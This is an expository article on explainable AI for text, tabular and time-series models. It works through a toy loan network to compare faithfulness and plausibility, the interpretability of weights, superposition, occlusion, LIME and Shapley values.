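# Explaining individual neural network predictions on text, tables and other non-perceptual data

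## What it means to explain one prediction

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic, using numbers that a training procedure has set from examples. People use them to sort loan applications, patient records and film reviews into classes. Explaining one prediction means saying why the network gave this output for this input, such as why it rejected this loan application or labelled this review positive. Researchers call this field explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Some of its best-known results are coloured overlays on photographs, which work poorly for text, tables, time series, graphs and DNA sequences.

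### From input to decision

A classifier is a network that assigns its input to one of several classes. The input consists of features, which are the units an explanation can name, such as a column of a table, a word, a time step or an atom in a molecule. The network can only do arithmetic, so non-numeric inputs must first be converted to numbers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Table columns that hold categories often get embeddings too.

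The numbers then pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, very often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every applicant, while the activations change with each input. Finally, the classifier gives each class a score, also called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. When there are only two classes, one score is enough, and its sign gives the decision. Many explanation methods also use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

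A loan model with three yes/no inputs is small enough to check by hand. A is 1 if the applicant has high debt, B is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and C is 1 if the applicant has been in work only a short time. The score is

score = 4·max(0, A + B − 1) + C − 2

and a positive score means refusal. This is a neural network, if a tiny one. A single hidden unit adds A and B, subtracts 1 and cuts the result off at zero. The output then takes four times that activation, adds C and subtracts 2. The applicant who wants an explanation has A = B = C = 1 and scores 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, which the standard formula converts to a 95% probability of refusal. An applicant with zeros throughout scores −2, or about 12%.

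| Debt and payments | Score if C = 0 | Score if C = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | −2 | −1 | approve |
| A = 1, B = 0 | −2 | −1 | approve |
| A = 0, B = 1 | −2 | −1 | approve |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 2 | 3 | refuse |

High debt and a missed payment together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. A method that credits features one at a time therefore has to divide the 4 between them, and the formula contains no rule for doing so. Short employment always adds 1 but never changes the decision, so it matters to the score but not to the refusal.

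Words combine in the same way. In "this movie was not bad", neither "not" nor "bad" is praise, yet the phrase is mildly approving. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) reports how two networks trained to judge film reviews classified this sentence. DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. The paper also measured the joint effect of pairs of words. "Not" and "bad" together pushed DistilBERT towards positive, whereas the simpler network had mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie" and "bad". A list of important words containing "not" and "bad" would fit both networks without showing this difference. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reproduces another case, in which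 a network got a sentence wrong because it missed the link between "never" and "fails".

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. The global explanation of the loan model is that it refuses anyone who has both high debt and a missed payment. Large networks rarely have a global explanation this short. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue for local explanation on this basis in *Anchors*, since "zooming in" on a single prediction can be feasible where a brief account of the whole model is not.

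One of their examples uses real lending data and a model built from 400 decision trees rather than a neural network. The model predicted bad loans for different reasons for different applicants. For some, a credit score of 649 or below was enough, almost regardless of everything else. For others, with scores between 649 and 699, the prediction also depended on the size of the loan.

A weakness of local explanations is that a reader may apply one to a case where it does not hold. Ribeiro and colleagues show a network for which "not" counts towards a positive label in one sentence but not in another. Someone who saw only the first explanation would predict the second label wrongly. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) place a third scope, the cohort, between local and global. It covers a subgroup of cases. They also found that users thought global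 explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones, but less practical.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. With a linear regression, the weights that make the prediction also explain it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure, run on a finished model without altering it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reserve "interpretability" for models whose behaviour a person can predict, audit or modify from their structure alone. The loan model clearly meets this definition.

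Rudin argued in 2018 that inherently interpretable models give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods can. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution that a claim of inherent interpretability still has to be verified. They cite attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh tokens against each other as it combines them. Several researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

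### Faithful and merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is best known for separating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. People conflate the two when they call an explanation good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness in much the same way and ties it to the model's behaviour on one particular input.

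Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the reason was a short time in work. The applicant may well accept this, since lenders do care about employment. But with C = 0 the score would have been 2, and the model would still have refused. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful as an account of the refusal, and nobody could discover that it is unfaithful just by reading it.

A developer can easily produce such explanations by training a second network on explanations that people have written, so that it composes a fluent reason for each decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this training rewards plausibility but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that had little to do with the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst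 outcome in this case. Credit decisions raise a similar worry, since United States law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused.

They argue that human judgement therefore has no place in measuring faithfulness. A person who could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing whether people work better with explanations than without doesn't measure faithfulness either. In an example they give, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model reached its answers. The example is artificial, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how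 often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and this will show on some inputs. If one counterexample is enough to reject a method, every method will eventually be rejected. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. This graded view is still in use, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). There is still no settled way to measure the degree of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that established formal measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

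### When nobody can check by eye

On a photograph, a heat map colours the regions that a method scores as important. If the network's answer is "beagle" and the colour falls on the grass, anyone can quickly see that something is odd. This checks only plausibility, and it can't show whether the fault is in the network or the map. Most people can't do the same check on a row of a transaction log or a string of DNA letters, because they have no idea what the right region would look like.

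*Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) points out that time series are not intuitive to people in the way that images and text are. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (2021) recommends heat maps over time series only for domain experts, and explanations based on changes to the input for everyone else. Anyone can read the highlighted words in a text, but they can easily mistake a sensible-looking highlight for one that is faithful to the model.

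In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), tables were the most common input, with 35 papers compared with 27 for images, 12 for time series and 4 for text.

Tables also have no natural blank value. Most methods that measure a feature's contribution compare the actual input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the feature's absence. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, observe that a black pixel, coded 0, can reasonably represent missing information. But in a column that uses 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four categories, 0 is one of the categories. Blurring, which removes information from an image by mixing each pixel with its neighbours, doesn't carry over to tables because their columns are in an arbitrary order. Haug and colleagues tried six kinds of baseline on five tabular data sets and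 found that none was best in every case. Drawing values uniformly from each feature's range had done well in earlier work on images, but on tables it often struggled to beat a random baseline.

In the loan model, B = 0 means a clean payment record, which is evidence in the applicant's favor rather than missing data. For someone with high debt, that record is what secures approval. Yet a comparison with the all-zero applicant gives it no credit, because B is 0 for both. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes this as a general defect of zero baselines with yes/no features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a zero baseline also produces different contributions for two equivalent linear models that encode gender differently. Using the mean as the baseline fixes the encoding problem, though the paper warns that a truly neutral baseline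 may not exist.

Features in a table also tend to be correlated. People with high debt are more likely to have missed a payment, so it is unclear what the applicant's score "without A" would be. One reading is to set A to 0 and keep the other features fixed, which gives −1. Another is to average the score over applicants who share the known values, B = C = 1. If nine in ten of those applicants have high debt, the average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6. High debt then accounts for 4 points on the first reading and 0.4 on the second, and both calculations are correct. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two readings are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

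For text, an explanation can score tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, tested whether the choice matters. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and compared the explanations for the same texts. The paired networks' explanations agreed more on the most important sentences than on the most important tokens. People asked to label the texts themselves were also more accurate with sentences highlighted than with scattered words highlighted. These results concern texts of several sentences, whereas a sentence-level explanation of "not bad at all" would be a single number.

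Phrases may be a workable compromise. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) reports a rank correlation between the model's importance values and one annotator's of 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The test set had only 30 examples, and the paper does not emphasize the result because phrases were hard to label. These correlations measure agreement with a person, so they are evidence about plausibility but not faithfulness.

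The decision to refuse the applicant could be explained in several ways. An attribution, the form Sarpong and Commey study, divides the 5-point difference between the baseline's score of −2 and the applicant's score of 3 among A, B and C. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. With no missed payment, for example, the score would have been −1 and the model would have approved the loan. Another kind of explanation identifies the past loans in the training data that most influenced the applicant's score. A fourth describes the features the network has formed internally, which here means a single hidden unit that becomes active only when high debt and a missed payment occur together. A language model can also give its reasons in words, but these may read well without matching the computation that produced the answer.

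## Why the learned weights do not explain a prediction

A network's weights and its input together determine its output, so a lender might try to explain a refusal by publishing the weights. This would work for the loan model, because it contains only six numbers and anyone can use them to calculate the scores of all eight possible applicants. Researchers give several reasons why it would fail for larger networks: many different sets of weights compute the same function, hidden units have no names, several concepts can share one unit, and a weight's effect depends on which units are active. These reasons differ in strength, and the lack of names and the sharing of units may owe much to how people currently train networks.

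### What makes a linear model readable

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The model

score = 2A + 2B + C − 3.5

makes the same eight decisions as the loan model, although its scores are different. Each weight belongs to one named column, and the effects add. A missed payment raises the score by 2 for every applicant, whatever else is on the form, so an applicant can read the reasons for a refusal straight off the formula.

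Even linear weights take some care to interpret. If a lender switches from recording income in dollars to thousands of dollars, the weight on income has to become a thousand times larger to give the same predictions. When two columns are strongly correlated, training can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on accuracy. But anyone who knows the units and the correlations can allow for both effects.

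In the loan network, C's weight can still be interpreted this way because C connects directly to the score. The weights on A and B are harder to interpret because they lead into a hidden unit.

### Different weights, same predictions

The hidden unit contributes 4·max(0, A + B − 1) to the score. The lender could multiply everything that enters the unit by 10 and divide what leaves it by 10, giving 0.4·max(0, 10A + 10B − 10). Every applicant would get the same score, because max(0, kz) equals k·max(0, z) for any positive number k. The weight on A is 1 in the original network and 10 in the rescaled version, while the weight on C is 1 in both. Someone comparing the raw weights would conclude that debt counts as much as short employment in the original and ten times as much in the rescaled version.

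Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, so a label like "unit 7" has no meaning outside one particular trained network.

Rescaling and reordering are fairly easy to deal with. Multiplying the weights along the path from A to the score gives 1 × 4 in one version and 10 × 0.4 in the other, which is 4 both times, and the order of the units doesn't matter if nobody relies on it. A different formula causes more trouble:

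score = 4A − 4·max(0, A − B) + C − 2

This network gives all eight applicants the same scores as the original, but its hidden unit is active only for someone with high debt and a clean payment record. Here debt counts against everyone and a clean record cancels it, whereas in the original neither debt nor a missed payment counts alone. The difference would matter to an engineer studying how the program calculates, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what the refusal depended on, because both networks give the same score to every possible application.

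Embeddings allow even more ways to change the weights without changing the predictions. Suppose a network represents salaried work as (1, 0) and self-employment as (0, 1), and a unit in the next layer adds the two coordinates with weights 3 and 1. The unit receives 3 for a salaried applicant and 1 for a self-employed one. It receives the same values if the embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the weights are 2 and 1. The first coordinate marks salaried work in the first version but is the same for both categories in the second. Any reversible mixing of the coordinates leaves the predictions unchanged if the next layer's weights undo it. The same is largely true of word embeddings, which have hundreds of coordinates. An explanation that people can use therefore has to treat the whole embedding as one feature, such as "employment type" or a word.

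### Naming a unit from its examples

Training adjusts weights to reduce errors but doesn't label the hidden units. The loan model's unit is easy to name because it has only two inputs, both named. In a large network, a unit may have hundreds of inputs, most of them from other unnamed units. Researchers often try to name such a unit by collecting the network inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for something they have in common.

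In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a researcher who looks at only one collection of sentences can be fairly confident about what a neuron represents and still be wrong. They studied a version of the language model BERT that represents a sentence by 768 numbers, which they treated as neurons. They ran the same unaltered model on several collections and found the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 in each. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

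To find out how common this was, the researchers showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from single neurons, 27 of 33 sets from random directions (random mixtures of all 768 numbers), and only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

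The result for random directions is the most damaging, because we would not expect an arbitrary mixture to represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it mainly to the geometry of the embeddings. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the extreme sentences differ between collections. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

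BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the word-neuron pairs checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four collections. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a pattern, so most of these patterns did not hold across all four. Similarly, a bank that named a hidden unit after studying mortgage applicants could not safely assume that the name also fit credit card applicants.

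### Several concepts in one unit

If a network needs to represent more concepts than a layer has units, it can use superposition, in which concepts correspond to overlapping directions rather than separate units. Suppose a layer of two units has to record whether a text is about sport, law or medicine. It can give the topics directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0) for sport, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for medicine. To read off a topic, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that topic's coordinates and adds the results.

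| Topics present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sport reading | Law reading | Medicine reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sport and law | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A text about law alone gives a sport reading of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Replacing negative values with zero removes this interference when only one topic is present. When two topics are present, the reading for each falls to 0.5, and when all three are present, all three readings are zero. The arrangement therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. Unit 1 responds to all three topics, so it can't be labelled with a single topic, and changing any weight attached to it affects all three.

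*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks store concepts in this way and can compute with them while they overlap. This can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical construction that fits 64 small circuits into layers of 21 units, if only one circuit is active at a time.

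It is less clear how far superposition prevents people from interpreting the units of real language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the eight-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 8B on making verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". When they kept about 200 unit activations and replaced the rest with average values, the model's preference for the correct verb hardly changed. Sparse autoencoders, which learn substitute units, each meant to match a single concept, needed about as many. Earlier studies had measured the layer's output, after another set of weights has mixed the units together. Measuring before this mixing made the necessary set about 100 times smaller.

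Individual units may thus be more informative than overlapping concepts would suggest, at least for a narrow grammatical task. But a task can depend on few units even if each has several meanings. Arora and colleagues also found the important units by measuring how activations affected the output on example sentences, which is impossible with the weights alone.

### Weights that matter only for some inputs

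In the loan model, the weight on A is always 1, but high debt raises the score only for someone who has also missed a payment. With a clean record, the hidden unit stays inactive whatever A is. The weight on A does not show which case applies unless B is also known.

The same thing happens in large networks on a much greater scale. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network appears to use only some of its weights on any one input. Some weights feed units that stay at zero, and others respond to activation patterns that the input doesn't produce. A full list of weights therefore covers everything the network might do for any applicant, and most of it may be irrelevant to the one who is asking.

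This problem would remain even if every unit had a reliable name. An explanation of one prediction has to combine the weights with the activations for that input, as gradients do for small changes.

### Training networks to be readable

Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, so the resulting weights are unsurprisingly hard to read. A different kind of training might produce more readable ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides some evidence for this. In its toy models of 1,000 features, how much the models relied on superposition depended on weight decay, a standard training setting that controls how strongly weights shrink towards zero.

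In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Most of the models had eight layers, each with 2,048 channels for passing information on. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections per unit, a network has little opportunity to spread one concept over many units.

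They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second unit's value to the place where the text ends.

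Another circuit closes nested lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistakes. This successful prediction is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

But Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors work fastest on dense blocks of numbers. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and do not expect the method to produce frontier models. A credit model is far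 smaller, so a lender might be able to afford the extra computing, but the experiments covered only code.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Parameter decomposition splits an ordinary trained network's weights into simpler parts in an attempt to make the network readable. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, few of which are needed for any given input. They had not yet scaled the method beyond toy models. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called the earlier method impractical because it took too much computation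 and was sensitive to its settings, and introduced a version that could handle slightly larger networks.

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four layers of a small language model, which has 67 million weights including its embeddings, into parts. Each part consists of two lists of numbers, one determining which pattern of activations the part responds to and the other what it adds to the layer's output. A helper network estimates which parts matter for each token. To check these estimates during training, a search procedure switches off supposedly unnecessary parts in the most harmful combinations it can find, and any change in the model's output counts as an error. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the average token needed 205 of them. Some have obvious roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but".

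The decomposition is still rough. With only the parts marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer search could still find combinations of "unnecessary" parts that wreck the output when switched off. The decomposition also leaves out the embeddings, which make up more than half of the model's weights.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Based on its published dimensions, the helper network has more than 500 million weights, around eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The procedure processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train that model.

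In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report a related method that works on Qwen-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. They note that weights can be split up in many equally valid ways, and they use the model's activations to narrow the choice. The helper network for the 67-million-weight model also takes activations as input, so neither method explains a prediction from the weights alone.

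## Removing features: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

A lender can also remove a feature from the application and run the model again. If the score falls when the missed payment is removed, the missed payment was raising it. This method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works for any model that accepts new inputs. It measures a feature's contribution as the change in the output when the feature is absent. The size of that change depends on the baseline value used in the feature's place.

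### One feature at a time

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output moves. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, write this as

contribution of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f is the model, x is the input, and "x without i" is the same input with feature i at its baseline value.

The refused applicant has A = B = C = 1 and a score of 3. With zeros as the baseline, removing high debt lowers the score to −1, so high debt contributes 4. Removing the missed payment also lowers it to −1, so that contributes 4 too. Removing short employment lowers it to 2, so that contributes 1. These contributions add up to 9, but the applicant scores only 5 points more than the all-zero applicant. Occlusion double-counts the 4 points added by the combination of high debt and a missed payment, because removing either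 feature removes all 4 points.

Occlusion can also understate a feature's contribution. Suppose another lender's model adds 4 points if an applicant has high debt, a missed payment, or both. If an applicant has both, removing one leaves the 4 points in place, so occlusion gives each feature a contribution of zero. Similarly, in a review that calls a film "superb" and "excellent", neither word may seem to matter.

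Adding one feature at a time to the all-zero applicant gives 0, 0 and 1 instead. High debt adds 4 points if the missed payment is already present and none otherwise.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the members and the change in the score from the baseline as their earnings. We add the features to the baseline in every possible order and record how much each one changes the score when we add it. A feature's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all the orders.

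| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Whichever of A and B arrives second gets the 4 points. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 2 on average, and the total is the required 5.

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, |S| the number of features in S, and n the total number of features. Then

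φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. For A, the possible sets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and A adds 0, 4, 0 and 4 to them. The result is 4/6 + 4/3 = 2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They considered every explanation that consists of a starting value plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements:

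- **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the contributions add up to the model's output. Occlusion breaks this rule when it arrives at 9 instead of 5.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is missing from the input gets a contribution of zero.
- **Consistency.** If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its contribution doesn't fall. If the lender raised the joint penalty for debt and missed payments from 4 points to 6, A's contribution would rise from 2 to 3.

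This is a strong argument for Shapley values, but the proof assumes that a definition of an absent feature has already been chosen. If zero represents absence, the missingness property gives a clean payment record, recorded as zero missed payments, an attribution of zero. The lender can't use the proof to determine whether zero was a sensible choice.

The requirements also allow different models to have the same explanation. A second model with the score 2A + 2B + C − 2 gives the refused applicant the same score (3), baseline (−2) and Shapley values (2, 2 and 1) as the original. But without the missed payment, the second model would score this applicant at 1 and still refuse, while the original would score −1 and approve. The Shapley values therefore don't show whether clearing the missed payment would have led to approval.

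### Fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route with LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complicated model may behave almost like a linear one in a small region around one input, and a linear model's weights are easy to read. LIME therefore fits a linear model to the network's outputs in that region:

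1. Describe the input as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of a text.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using at most K parts so that a person can read it.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

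L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Ω(g) penalizes complicated explanations, here by limiting them to at most K nonzero weights. Each copy is weighted by π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and the width σ determines how quickly π(z) falls as D grows.

One example in the LIME paper is a support vector machine, not a neural network, that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem.

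The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we can fit the linear model exactly. LIME normally fits probabilities, but we use scores here to keep the arithmetic simple. We only have to choose how much weight to give each input.

| Neighbourhood | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Fitted score, refused applicant | Fitted score, all-zero applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs count equally | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
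| Each change to the application divides the weight by three | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.75 | −4.25 |
| Only the applicant and the three single changes | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| The loan model itself | | | | 3 | −2 |

All three fits are correct for their neighbourhoods. The narrowest reproduces the occlusion result and matches the model exactly on the four inputs it covers, but it is badly wrong about the all-zero applicant. The widest is off by 1 point for all eight applicants, including the one who asked for the explanation. The width σ determines whether high debt gets 2 points or 4, and most readers of a LIME explanation won't know which width produced it.

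Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. This is sensible, though a good fit applies only to the neighbourhood that the method used.

LIME's explanations also depend on chance, because most inputs have too many possible copies to run them all. Suppose LIME ran the loan model only four times and weighted the runs equally. If it drew the applicant and the three copies with a single change, it would report 4, 4 and 1. If it drew the all-zero applicant and the three applicants with one problem each, it would report 0, 0 and 1. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting by distance made their method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates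 several sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook. Larger samples reduce the random variation between explanations, but they don't help with the choice of width.

### Shapley values by regression

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and Shapley values have the same additive form, and asked whether some choice of weights would make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. It does if the regression has no complexity penalty and gives a copy with k of its n features present the weight

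(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) · k · (n − k) ]

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k features from n. They called the resulting method KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the fit must match the model exactly for both the baseline and the applicant. In the loan model, the other six inputs all get a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is again 2, 2 and 1.

The equal-weight fit gave the same three numbers only because no interaction in this model involves more than two features. If the model added 12 points only when all three features were present, the equal-weight fit would give each feature 3 points, while each feature's Shapley value would be 4.

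*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as a local linear fit with a particular neighbourhood. The neighbourhood is odd because a copy of the input with only one feature left gets the same weight as a copy with only one feature removed. With ten features, each of these copies gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five features present. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more features are removed.

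An exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features, and a table with 20 columns has more than a million sets. KernelSHAP therefore also works from a sample when there are many features, so its results vary from run to run. But it uses the sample well. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared this kind of regression with averaging over a random selection of orders. The regression was much more accurate on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other using 3 out of 100.

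### Two meanings of an absent column

For a table, we can fill in an absent feature in two main ways. Marginal absence replaces it with values from other people in the data, regardless of the applicant's remaining features. Conditional absence uses values only from people who match the applicant on those remaining features. High debt was worth either 4 points or 0.4 in the earlier loan model, depending on which method we used.

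A smaller example makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a model's output is simply A, and the table also has a column D that always equals A. Each is 1 for half of the people, and both are 1 for this applicant. The average output is then:

| Features present | Marginal absence | Conditional absence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 |

With marginal absence, knowing D never changes the output, so D gets 0 and A gets 0.5. With conditional absence, knowing D reveals A, so whichever is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.25.

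The marginal version better describes what the model uses. It gives column D a contribution of zero, which is right because the lender could scramble that column without changing any decision. It is also easy to calculate. But it runs the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with A = 1 and D = 0. This does no harm when the model ignores D, but a network that has learned from both columns was never trained on such people, so its output for them might be almost anything.

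The conditional version avoids impossible combinations of feature values and shows which features carry the information behind a decision. If a model reads postcodes and postcodes reveal race, the conditional version can give race some of the credit even though the model never receives it. Someone investigating discrimination may well want this, but an engineer looking for the column that caused an error could waste time on one the model ignores. Estimating how the features depend on each other is also hard when there are many of them.

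The name SHAP is used for both conditional and marginal absence. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional absence, but then simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which makes conditional absence the same as marginal absence. A further shortcut is to replace each absent feature with its average. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of absence is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, so writing only "we used SHAP" leaves out important information about the method.

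The choice matters especially when people use explanations to learn about the world and not only about the model. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) surveyed 1,151 research articles on explainable AI and science and found that 4.9% used explanations to propose new scientific hypotheses. Of these, 70% used SHAP. The preprint also describes a test in which a model was trained on diabetes data altered so that age had no correlation with the disease. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance. The preprint treats this as an error, and it would be one for a doctor who wanted to learn about diabetes. But a model can pick up a useless feature from noise in its training data, in which case the explanation may be correct about the model.

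In a related test, Tan and colleagues took a column that had been pure noise during training and made it follow the model's output when they generated the explanations. LIME and SHAP gave the column credit, which the researchers considered undeserved. An exact marginal calculation gives zero to any column the model ignores, so the credit may have come from estimation error, or the model may have used the column slightly. The researchers' correction reduced the problem by an average of only 1.8% on synthetic data.

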